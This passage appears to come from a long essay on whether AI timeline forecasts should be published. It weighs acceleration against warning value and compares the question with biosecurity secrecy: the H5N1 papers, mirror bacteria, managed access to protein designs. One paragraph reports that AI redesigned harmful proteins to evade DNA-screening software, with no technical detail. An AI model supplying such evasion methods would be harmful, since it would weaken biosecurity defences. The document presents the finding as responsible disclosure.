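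He also expected some of the acceleration to be given back only where investment was low, as it was for agents in 2023. In a footnote he pointed out that the amount given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by one day makes AI arrive exactly one day earlier. Investment in agents is no longer low. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents at the company's public prices. A researcher who publishes something about agents today should assume that much less than half of the acceleration will be given back.

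Another commenter pointed out that the argument depends on there being a later period in which to use the time gained. If the next large jump in capability causes a catastrophe, slower progress after it is worth nothing.

Some of the sharpest criticism concerned Christiano's claim that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they work through steps that people can read. One critic expected developers to train agents on complicated tasks from start to finish, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Christiano guessed in reply that such training would make at most a marginal difference to agents' performance. OpenAI's o1 later improved greatly through reinforcement learning, which favours the critic's view. But o1 also reasoned at length in words, as Christiano had expected future systems to do.

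This critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another participant was much less sure than Christiano that faster progress on agents was harmless, but agreed with him about the value of understanding and thought that value alone justified substantial sharing. Likewise, someone can support publishing a forecast without believing that acceleration is good, as long as they think the forecast's value outweighs the harm from acceleration.

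Publishing test results could also encourage companies to compete for the highest score. The commenter who raised this suggested publishing only the best result any model achieved on each task, without naming the model. Governments would still learn what AI can do, but the race models suggest that hiding comparisons between developers isn't always safer.

### What secrecy costs

Private estimates are hard to correct, and safety researchers who rely on a mistaken forecast may spend years on work that doesn't fit the AI systems people build. The participant who argued for openness in the 2019 discussion about Taylor's essay was sceptical of any reasoning that hadn't been written down and exposed to public criticism.

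Outside reviewers can find problems even in an AI company's own analysis. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A forecaster working alone could easily make the same mistakes, and if the forecast stayed private, no outside reviewer could point them out.

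Secrecy also makes people repeat each other's work. If 30 safety researchers each spend two weeks reconstructing a forecast that one of them could have published, they spend more than a year of work in total. Some repetition is useful, since independent forecasts that agree are better evidence than one forecast. But researchers can compare their forecasts only if they share them, preferably after each has finished without seeing the others.

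Openness reduces duplication among capabilities researchers too, which is one reason Bostrom thinks it probably speeds up AI. Unlike shared code, a shared forecast may be of more use to safety researchers, funders and governments than to developers, who mostly learn how fast AI is improving from their own experiments.

Private estimates also can't provide common knowledge, where everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Without common knowledge, companies that would each support a slowdown may still race, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms suggests.

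Secrecy can also damage trust. If a researcher says that estimates of when AI will advance are too dangerous to discuss, and that the reasons are too dangerous to explain, outsiders can't check the claim. One participant in the 2019 discussion argued that distrusting such researchers punishes the honest ones, who must either reveal something dangerous or lose their reputation. This distrust might also affect the quality of safety research, since the field is small and its members would feel pressure to choose work they can talk about. Another participant replied that they wouldn't believe someone who refused to explain the danger even in general terms, and thought it more likely that an exclusive group was protecting itself.

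The same participant pointed out that researchers can explain a danger through historical cases or hypothetical examples, or ask someone both sides trust to look at the evidence. But the MIRI commenter imagined having five reasons for privacy, only three of them safe to mention. Listeners might mistake those three for the whole case and reject it.

The same discussion contained a more general argument against secrecy. If the public would act more wisely with better beliefs about AI strategy, researchers should inform it, and if they think the public should have worse beliefs, the public has reason to distrust them. The reply was that this reasoning applies to almost any subject, so it provides only a starting assumption in favor of openness, which a specific reason to think a topic is dangerous can outweigh. That seems right, but it means that anyone who wants secrecy should have a specific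 reason, and "AI timelines" as a whole is a very broad topic to keep secret.

### How a belief can spread without its reasons

In another 2019 discussion, someone who had heard that MIRI's leaders privately expected AGI very soon asked whether it was true. A participant replied that for about two years, people in the wider community that worried about AI had talked about dates in hushed tones and seemed frightened, but had rarely explained why. Many well-informed people had explicitly recommended not sharing information about it. The participant suspected that many others now expected AGI soon mainly because they had seen respected people become scared.

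The participant compared this to 50 passengers waiting for a cancelled train. Only a few can see the board that shows the new platform, but when they start walking, everyone follows. The followers do well because the people in front know where to go. But the participant had also sometimes been first off a train at an unfamiliar station, guessed which way the exit was, and found everyone following. People at the back of the crowd can't tell whether those in front know the way or are guessing.

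Economists call this an information cascade. People sensibly copy others who seem to know more, but after a while the number of believers no longer reflects the amount of evidence. Suppose ten informed people say that AGI is near, each judges such questions correctly 60% of the time, and a listener starts with even odds. The listener should be about 98% confident that they are right if all ten judged independently, but only 60% confident if nine of them copied the first. Without hearing their reasons, the listener can't tell which figure to use.

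Others objected that MIRI had not hidden its views. It had said publicly that its senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner than they had expected. But its public statements were mild. MIRI's combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote that nobody could forecast the year. The person who had asked the original question already knew about these statements and replied that they didn't sound like the private ones.

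The account is one person's impression, and the participant admitted that secrecy made it hard to know how carefully the people involved had considered its downsides. It also doesn't show that the frightened people were wrong. AI has advanced very quickly since 2019, and some people who took early dates on trust may have been right, even though they never heard the reasons for those dates.

Publishing a date without its reasons may cause little acceleration, but the date is the easiest part of an estimate to copy. A forecaster can reduce this problem by saying how much of the estimate comes from personal analysis and how much from other people's opinions. If a forecaster moves a date three years earlier because two friends at AI companies seem worried, readers who already know about those friends' worries shouldn't count the forecast as new evidence.

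### Whether a doubtful estimate is cheap to publish

Both sides of the discussion about Taylor's essay accepted that publishing is less dangerous when the author is likely to be wrong. This is true of research leads. If a forecaster names two methods that don't work together, developers who try to combine them waste time, and the capability may come slightly later.

A forecaster who is very unsure of a technical idea can treat that doubt as a reason to publish it, but the same doubt about a date is a reason for care. Investors and governments can react to a forecast for 2030 as soon as they believe it, and they won't find out until 2030 whether it was right. A wrong date can therefore cause as much acceleration as a correct one (the assumption in the last row of the table), while helping safety less or even harming it.

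A wrong date also misleads the people it is meant to help. The leader of an American campaign for a pause in AI development has seen people abandon projects that might have done the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. She thought they often ended up with worse projects, partly because they treated a median date as a deadline and ignored the large chance that AGI would come later. An estimate that is too distant leads people to start too late.

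The campaigner concluded that forecasts get too much attention, because most changes to them shouldn't affect a good plan. Her campaign asks for the same pause whether AGI is two years away or ten. If everyone had such a plan, a public estimate would be worth little and a mistaken one would do little harm. But many decisions do depend on dates, such as whether to train new safety researchers for five years or put experienced ones on urgent problems. Someone who disagreed with her said that evidence-based forecasts had already brought AI risk to the attention of governments with many other concerns.

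Planners are less likely to be misled if the forecaster publishes a wide distribution and updates it. A mistaken estimate kept private can still mislead a few people, including the forecaster, and may do so for longer because nobody corrects it. The harm from a public error depends on how many people act on it before someone notices, so a doubtful estimate is more dangerous in a speech to a head of government than in a technical report for other forecasters.

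### What companies now publish about automated research

Keeping an estimate private does much less to prevent acceleration once the companies building AI publish similar information. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released measurements of how far AI had taken over their own research.

On 6 September OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warned that these measures are hard to interpret, because its computing power had also grown and people might become the bottleneck in the work that agents couldn't do. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

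The figures Anthropic published on 17 September use a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal records, including Slack messages, that its model Claude had reached this level in 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

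Anyone can turn such figures into a forecast. If the 26% kept rising by about 25 points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028, close to OpenAI's target. This forecast is poor because two measurements don't show the shape of a trend and AL4 still requires a human supervisor, but a competitor who wanted a rough date wouldn't need a safety researcher's private estimate. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, so outsiders will soon have more than two measurements.

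OpenAI and Anthropic gave public reasons for disclosure. OpenAI wanted an informed public debate and shared standards of measurement, and it thought governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing AI development (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). It also urged other developers to publish similar measurements (Yeni Şafak, *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, 2026). Impressive figures also help these companies attract the customers, investors and staff they want.

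Some of the information is useful to planners and could only have come from inside a company. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that when a company restricts work on one model, it will put the computing power to other uses. A government that wanted to slow AI research by restricting one model would need to know this.

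Anthropic's figures could also help someone estimate when AI safety will advance, which depends heavily on resources. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Reuters reports that Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

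Outsiders have already used company data to make their own estimates. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line of code was as good as before, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed with him. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic itself thought the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain, which weakens the assumption about quality. The public has an estimate, its main assumption and a reason to doubt that assumption only because Anthropic published the number.

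### What withholding can still achieve

The companies still withhold much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks couldn't show how much AI was speeding up its own development, so it offered internal evidence. But Tom's Hardware noted that the report didn't separate the gains due to AI improving AI from those due to more computing power, more data and human research. OpenAI wrote that it would balance openness against security and protecting its proprietary information.

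Withholding can therefore still protect methods that only a few people know and confidential facts about a particular company. Withholding a bare date in the late 2020s achieves much less. If there is a 90% chance that rivals already know everything they would learn from a researcher's date, the loss from the harmful estimate in the table falls from 1.7 points to less than 0.2.

A respected independent forecaster might still cause some acceleration by confirming an early date. Investors may discount OpenAI's target because the company benefits from optimism, but take the same year more seriously from someone with no financial stake. For the same reason, an independent forecaster with a later date, such as Taylor, could help calm a race. If safety researchers stay silent while companies announce targets, the public will hear mainly from people who profit from early dates.

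The two companies' measures also can't be used to tell who is ahead, because OpenAI counted how much work its agents did, while Anthropic rated how independently its model worked. An outside forecaster who put both companies on the same scale would tell each of them something new about its rival, even if all the numbers were public. The race models suggest this could make the companies more or less careful, depending on how close they are and how much a small lead matters.

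An independent estimate would add the most by covering safety. Neither company said in its September measurements when it expected to be able to make an automated researcher safe. A forecaster who estimated that date and explained which problems were causing the delay would help governments judge whether March 2028 is too early, and would tell competitors little about how to build an automated researcher.

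## Comparing the decision with secrecy in biosecurity

AI forecasters have no settled practice for handling the sensitive parts of an estimate, such as an inside-view account or private data. Biologists have more experience, having argued for over twenty years about whether to publish results that could help someone cause an epidemic. Governments, funders and journals have written rules for these decisions, and several are old enough to judge by what happened afterwards.

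### How biologists judge dangerous information

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, apply Bostrom's concept of an information hazard to biology. They argue that information about a dangerous organism is coming to matter more than samples of it, though most security rules still concern the samples. Much of this information is "dual-use", meaning it can help both people who fight disease and people who want to cause it, and no clear line separates the dangerous part from the rest.

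The danger of publishing information depends partly on who might misuse it. Publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, because they already know it or soon will. But even an easy discovery can be dangerous to publicise if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never make it themselves.

Lewis and his co-authors also compare a new result with what is already public. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to reveal, and revealing any one piece is less dangerous while many others are missing. The danger can grow as technology gets cheaper, so biologists should consider future misuse too. When nobody knows how dangerous a result is, they usually recommend caution, because underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating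 it.

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a paper reporting that their modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make smallpox resist vaccines too. Some experts thought the researchers should not have published the paper. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and his co-authors think that a result whose worst outcome threatens civilisation needs an unusually strong reason for publication.

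Warnings about a dangerous technology can encourage others to pursue it. When countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that Western powers thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too. News coverage can add to the problem. After scientists reported assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, journalists spelled out the implications. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argues that this coverage spread the dangerous information efficiently. A published estimate that AI capabilities will advance soon could have a similar effect if a government infers from it that its rivals think the technology is worth having.

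### The rules in 2026

The US government adopted its first general policy on dual-use biology in March 2012. It required extra review for federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and could be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the policies that followed. They concentrated on funding decisions, which officials make before a dangerous result exists, and none covered privately funded research.

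A 2013 framework for bird flu research included a rule that Epstein considers especially important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Officials could fund work on a more transmissible virus only if natural evolution could produce that virus. Otherwise the laboratory would create a danger that people would probably never have faced, and the research would have little benefit. The 2024 policy left this rule out.

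In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy. The deadlines had passed without one when Reason (2025) reported on the delay that September. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project only might do this, an independent body must review it first. The policy requires assessing each project's risk instead of relying on a fixed list of pathogens. Agencies plan to implement it in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

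The policy leaves most publication decisions to journals. Editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual for potentially dangerous manuscripts, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. But the policy's definition of serious harm includes information hazards, so a review body can consider the danger of the eventual paper when it decides whether the research should happen.

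Agencies can still fund purely computational biology, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology, rather than ban funding for it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). AI models have already designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

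Even supporters of strict rules on risky pathogen research worry that the new U.S. policy is vaguely worded. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria. AI forecasters would face the same difficulty if they agreed to withhold anything "dangerous" without specifying which parts of an estimate that covered.

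### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread reliably from person to person. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

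The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, reviewed both papers but had no legal power over publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. But Fouchier had already publicly called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and newspapers had covered it widely, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Redaction could still protect the data, but the general idea was already public.

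In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February led 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries to write a letter calling for full publication.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, some of it classified. It now unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) includes both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that other countries would cooperate less if the United States appeared to be withholding useful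 health information.

The six dissenters had read the same manuscript from Fouchier and concluded that it would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that it would bring much benefit soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Since experts who had read the full text disagreed about whether it was dangerous, AI forecasters should expect similar disagreements about research leads, which are harder to assess than a completed experiment.

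The board also had a practical reason to change its mind. Ken Berns, one of its members, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board could not make redaction work because there was no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The Dutch government used export-control law to delay Fouchier's paper, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported in April, but *Science* published it in June.

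Both the majority and the dissenters asked for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. This was an early official request for what is now called managed access, giving sensitive material only to vetted people, in tiers, instead of publishing or destroying it. The board also wanted reviewers to identify problems early in a project rather than when a manuscript was ready. By then a scientist has a finished result, a career interest in publishing it, and often an audience that has already heard about it.

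### A toxin that turned out to be less dangerous

In 2013 two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The researchers asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence, so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. The journal agreed because no treatment existed.

This seemed responsible, but Lewis and his co-authors point out that it also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later obtained samples of the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original claims. These laboratories reported in 2016 that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

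The journal had accepted secrecy because of a claim about the danger, which then became harder to check. A commentary on the new tests also warned that obstructing competitors for personal or commercial reasons in the name of security would be unethical. AI companies that redact evidence about their progress have a similar conflict of interest.

Publishing the sequence would have carried some risk, but even states with weapons programmes had struggled to spread such toxins widely, and a terrorist would have needed considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon. Lewis and colleagues therefore think that at least limited disclosure might have been better. They compare the worst plausible misuse with the benefit of faster testing, and both would have been worth considering even if the first claims had been right.

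### The warning about mirror life

The closest biological parallel to a published AI timing estimate is a warning about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the natural enemies of bacteria might not attack it, so it could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe.

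They estimated that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. This supported their case for restraint, because it meant scientists could still stop before anyone had the means to do harm. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages so other scientists could examine their reasons.

The warning created an attention hazard because it drew malicious readers' attention to a possible weapon. The distant date reduced this hazard because nobody could act on the idea soon. The wording also helped, because "at least a decade" is a lower limit and will be wrong only if someone succeeds sooner, whereas a forecast of a single year can be too early or too late.

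Under the 2026 US policy, the government will not fund research to create mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that many of the scientists behind the warning wanted this. The policy mentions mirror organisms only in a brief footnote, so it's hard to tell how much the warning influenced it.

Holding back from creating mirror bacteria required little sacrifice. Few laboratories were working towards them, no industry depended on them, and the scientists who warned about them did not ask anyone to give up mirror-image molecules that might make useful drugs. AI companies, by contrast, would have to give up research that they expect to be extremely profitable. A published estimate is more likely to lead to restraint if it comes before companies have invested heavily, and if the people who would otherwise do the work are among those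 giving the warning.

### Managed access to protein designs

Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences from dangerous organisms. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often missed them. The team did not make the proteins. Before publishing, it privately told the software's developers, who improved their tools. On average, the improved tools detected about 97% of the designs that the team thought most likely to keep their harmful function.

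The paper described the weakness and the repair, but the team did not release all of its data and code. It gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that decides who may see it. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants have to identify themselves and explain what they want the material for, and those approved sign an agreement that limits how they can use and share it. The arrangement also allows for release once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

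The H5N1 board had no organisation willing to do this job. The protein team also had an easier problem, because DNA companies could act on the warning without seeing every design. From 13 October 2026, the US standard for screening DNA orders will cover what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard.

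### Which practices suit timing estimates

The table compares these biological secrets with an AI timing estimate.

| Question | Biology | AI timing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What is the secret? | A sequence or method that works whether or not its user trusts the author | A date and its reasons, which affect only people who believe them |
| Who might misuse it? | A few malicious people or a state weapons programme | Well-funded companies doing legal research |
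| Who reviews it? | Institutions, funders, journals and sometimes a government board | Usually the forecaster, a few colleagues and any employer |
| Can others check it? | Yes, if they have samples and a laboratory | Only by examining the reasons, until the date arrives |
| How long can secrecy be useful? | Possibly decades, or until a defence exists | Until the date arrives or others work it out |

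The H5N1 board's first plan, to publish the conclusion without the method, resembles publishing a date for an AI advance without the inside-view reasoning behind it. Readers lose more from the omission in the AI case. Once reviewers have confirmed that a contagious strain exists, a health official can prepare for it without knowing how to make it. No reviewer can confirm that AI will reach a certain level in 2030, so omitting the reasoning removes the main grounds for believing the date.

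Managed access is harder to adapt because it depends on telling legitimate users from dangerous ones. A public health agency and a terrorist have different affiliations and uses for a genetic sequence. But someone who speeds up dangerous AI may work for a respected company, have excellent credentials and mean no harm. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues warn in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI research can cause harm through hype and races as well as through deliberate misuse. Vetting an applicant's identity does little to prevent such harm. An access agreement for a research lead would also have to restrict what the reader worked on afterwards, which a company would find hard to accept.

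Managed access suits the evidence behind an estimated date much better than the date itself. A few reviewers can assess a company's unreleased test results on everyone else's behalf. But a date is useful mainly because many people can plan around it, and a government that learned it in confidence could not explain its plans to the public.

The leading AI developers resemble the few highly skilled misusers that Lewis et al. describe, so the danger of publishing an idea depends on whether those developers would struggle to discover it themselves. Epstein's "No Blue Sky" principle suggests also asking whether the idea would probably appear without the forecaster. A routine extrapolation of METR's time horizons probably would, but an unusual account of how to build an AI system might not.

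Reviewing a project before it starts also works for forecasts. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must assess their own proposals in writing, and a panel of at least five experts at their institution reviews potentially dangerous ones. The independent body can audit up to a quarter of the cases where scientists said there was no danger. A forecaster could do something much simpler, such as agreeing with two or three reviewers on what to do if private data revealed a research lead, before looking at the data. It is easier to agree on this before anyone has a striking result to announce.

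Joint review also helps with the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each publish the same secret, the least worried person decides for everyone. Suppose ten forecasters have the same dangerous idea, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they agreed to follow a majority vote, a wrong decision would be very unlikely, assuming they know about each other and do not all make the same mistake.

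Forecasters could also publish their disagreements, as the NSABB did. The board disclosed that a third of its members opposed releasing Fouchier's work, and why. A panel that withheld part of an AI estimate could report its vote and the general reasons on each side.

Biosecurity's legal penalties would not work for AI forecasts. US agencies enforce their rules mainly by withdrawing money, and they can make a scientist ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Losing that funding would not deter an independent forecaster or an AI company with private investors. The protein team's decision to wait for a repair is also hard to copy. Software makers could fix their tools within months, but nobody can solve the general problem of controlling very advanced AI before a forecast comes out. A forecaster who finds a specific weakness can at least report it to the people responsible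 for it before publishing.

Wasil and colleagues point out that withholding information is reversible, while publishing it often is not. This is a good reason to hold back a genetic sequence when in doubt, since it will be just as useful to health researchers next year. But a forecast becomes less useful as a warning the longer it is withheld. If a forecaster estimates that a capability will arrive in 2028 but doesn't publish the estimate until 2029, it will be too late to help people prepare.

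### Whether short timelines justify less caution

Secrecy may be as valuable when advanced AI is expected soon as when it is expected later, even though it would delay rivals less. Rivals in a fast-moving field would soon discover any research lead themselves, so withholding it might delay them by only one month, compared with two in a slower field. But if one year remains for preparation instead of two, a one-month delay is the same share of the remaining time, one twelfth.

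The bell-curve model used earlier for the gap between the capability and safety dates gives the same answer. If the two dates are equally likely to come first, halving the standard deviation from four years to two doubles how much each month of delay helps safety.

This equality holds only if the expected gap between the dates shrinks along with the uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster expects safety to arrive three years after the capability, whether the standard deviation is four years or two. If it is four years, a two-month delay raises the chance that safety comes first by about 1.3 percentage points. If it is two years, a one-month delay adds only about 0.6 points, because safety would have to arrive much earlier than expected for one month to matter. Some safety work also takes a fixed time. One more month won't let developers finish a six-month test if they have only three months left.

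Short timelines therefore don't clearly justify less care with research leads. They don't clearly justify more secrecy about dates either, because they also make early warning more valuable. A one-month delay in that warning hurts a government with two years to prepare more than one with ten.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Forecasting when AI will help people make biological weapons combines the problems of both fields, because the reasons given for a date may describe a weapon. The US Department of Defense and other agencies sought similar forecasts in 2016, before capable chatbots existed. They asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess the risks of synthetic biology and give a timeframe for new vulnerabilities. According to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, the resulting framework helps users identify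 the bottlenecks that still prevent certain kinds of misuse and monitor advances that might remove them.

A list of bottlenecks resembles the list of missing pieces in an AI estimate. Governments can use the list of bottlenecks to decide what to watch, but malicious groups can use it to learn what they lack. It helps governments more, because most such groups could not carry out the research needed to remove a bottleneck. Leading AI developers could do the research needed to supply the missing pieces in AI capabilities, so publishing a list of those pieces is riskier.

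In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked them to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The experts estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would lower the risk to 0.4%. The institute asked about deaths rather than particular weapons, so it could publish these numbers without describing an attack.

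Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the virology test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had apparently reached it by April 2025. SecureBio published the scores but not the full set of test questions. Anyone could therefore see, without access to the sensitive questions, that the experts' published dates were too late.

A high score does not prove that AI can help a beginner in a real laboratory. A 2025 trial found little sign that language models helped novices, and SecureBio and RAND later studied transcripts of what the models had told the novices. The models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. This finding affects the forecast because better models could soon give better advice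 but might take much longer to replace hands-on skill. The finding was also fairly safe to publish, since AI developers already want their models to be accurate.

SecureBio has also reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its findings. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* notes that SecureBio calls this the first external review of its kind. Readers cannot see the dangerous details, but they can learn whether an outside organisation that saw them agrees with the company's conclusions. A forecaster whose date depends on private evidence could ask for the same kind of review. The reviewer could say publicly whether the evidence supports the date without revealing the evidence itself.

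## Choosing what to release, to whom, and who decides

A forecaster can choose an option between full publication and silence, such as asking an outside reviewer to vouch for private evidence. The table lists the main options of this kind, which a forecaster can combine.

| Form of release | What it protects | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date alone | Research leads and private data | Readers can't check the date, and it spreads easily | The reasons are sensitive and the author has little influence |
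| The whole distribution, the outside-view reasons, and how much reasoning the author is withholding | The inside-view account | Readers can partly infer what the hidden reasoning implies | Planners need reasons they can check |
| Delayed release | A research lead, until others find it or a defence exists | Warning time | Someone can use the delay to prepare |
| Private review by trusted critics | Everything, if the critics keep quiet | Possible leaks, and critics who may share the author's assumptions | The author is unsure of the reasoning or its danger |
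| Disclosure to a government or outside evaluator | Everything, from rivals and investors | The public can't plan, and a government may start racing | Only the recipient can check the evidence or act on it |

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, and it published their answers without their reasons (MIRI, 2024). The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answered under ten years, and one answered 52. Readers could see that the researchers disagreed, but not whether they had reached their answers independently or copied each other.

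In 2020 Ajeya Cotra did nearly the opposite with her draft report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, on when AI would have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. She shared the whole draft, including a quantitative model, on a research forum and asked for comments. But she asked readers not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting only its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because it might contain errors and did not yet represent the funder's institutional view. She did not mention a risk of speeding up AI, so her request is a poor precedent for keeping dates secret. She was worried about conclusions spreading without their reasons, which is what happens when a forecaster publishes only a date.

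### How much a partial release reveals

The second form in the table is the compromise that a participant in the 2019 discussion proposed to the MIRI commenter. It reveals more than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster says that public trends alone give a 25% chance of a capability by 2031, that the final answer is 41%, and that private technical reasons make up 40% of the judgement. If the final answer is a weighted average, the private reasons give a probability *x* such that

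0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × *x* = 41%,

so *x* is 65%. A competitor now knows that the hidden reasoning points to an early date, though not what it is. If the forecaster says only that private reasons make up between a quarter and a half of the judgement, *x* could be anywhere from 57% to 89%. This is vaguer, but the competitor can still tell that the hidden evidence points to an earlier date than the public trends do.

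A delay protects a research lead only until someone else finds the same idea. If someone else has a 30% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 51% chance that it will be public within two years. Delay makes most sense when safety researchers have a definite use for the time, such as testing a defence.

Private review lets a forecaster find out whether an idea has already failed elsewhere, but each new reader might leak it. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI alignment company Conjecture, calculates this risk for the company's own staff. If 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is only 21%. It is 74% if each person is 99% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. With three critics who are each 95% reliable, the chance that all three keep a secret is 86%, so a few well-chosen critics are much safer than a large mailing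 list.

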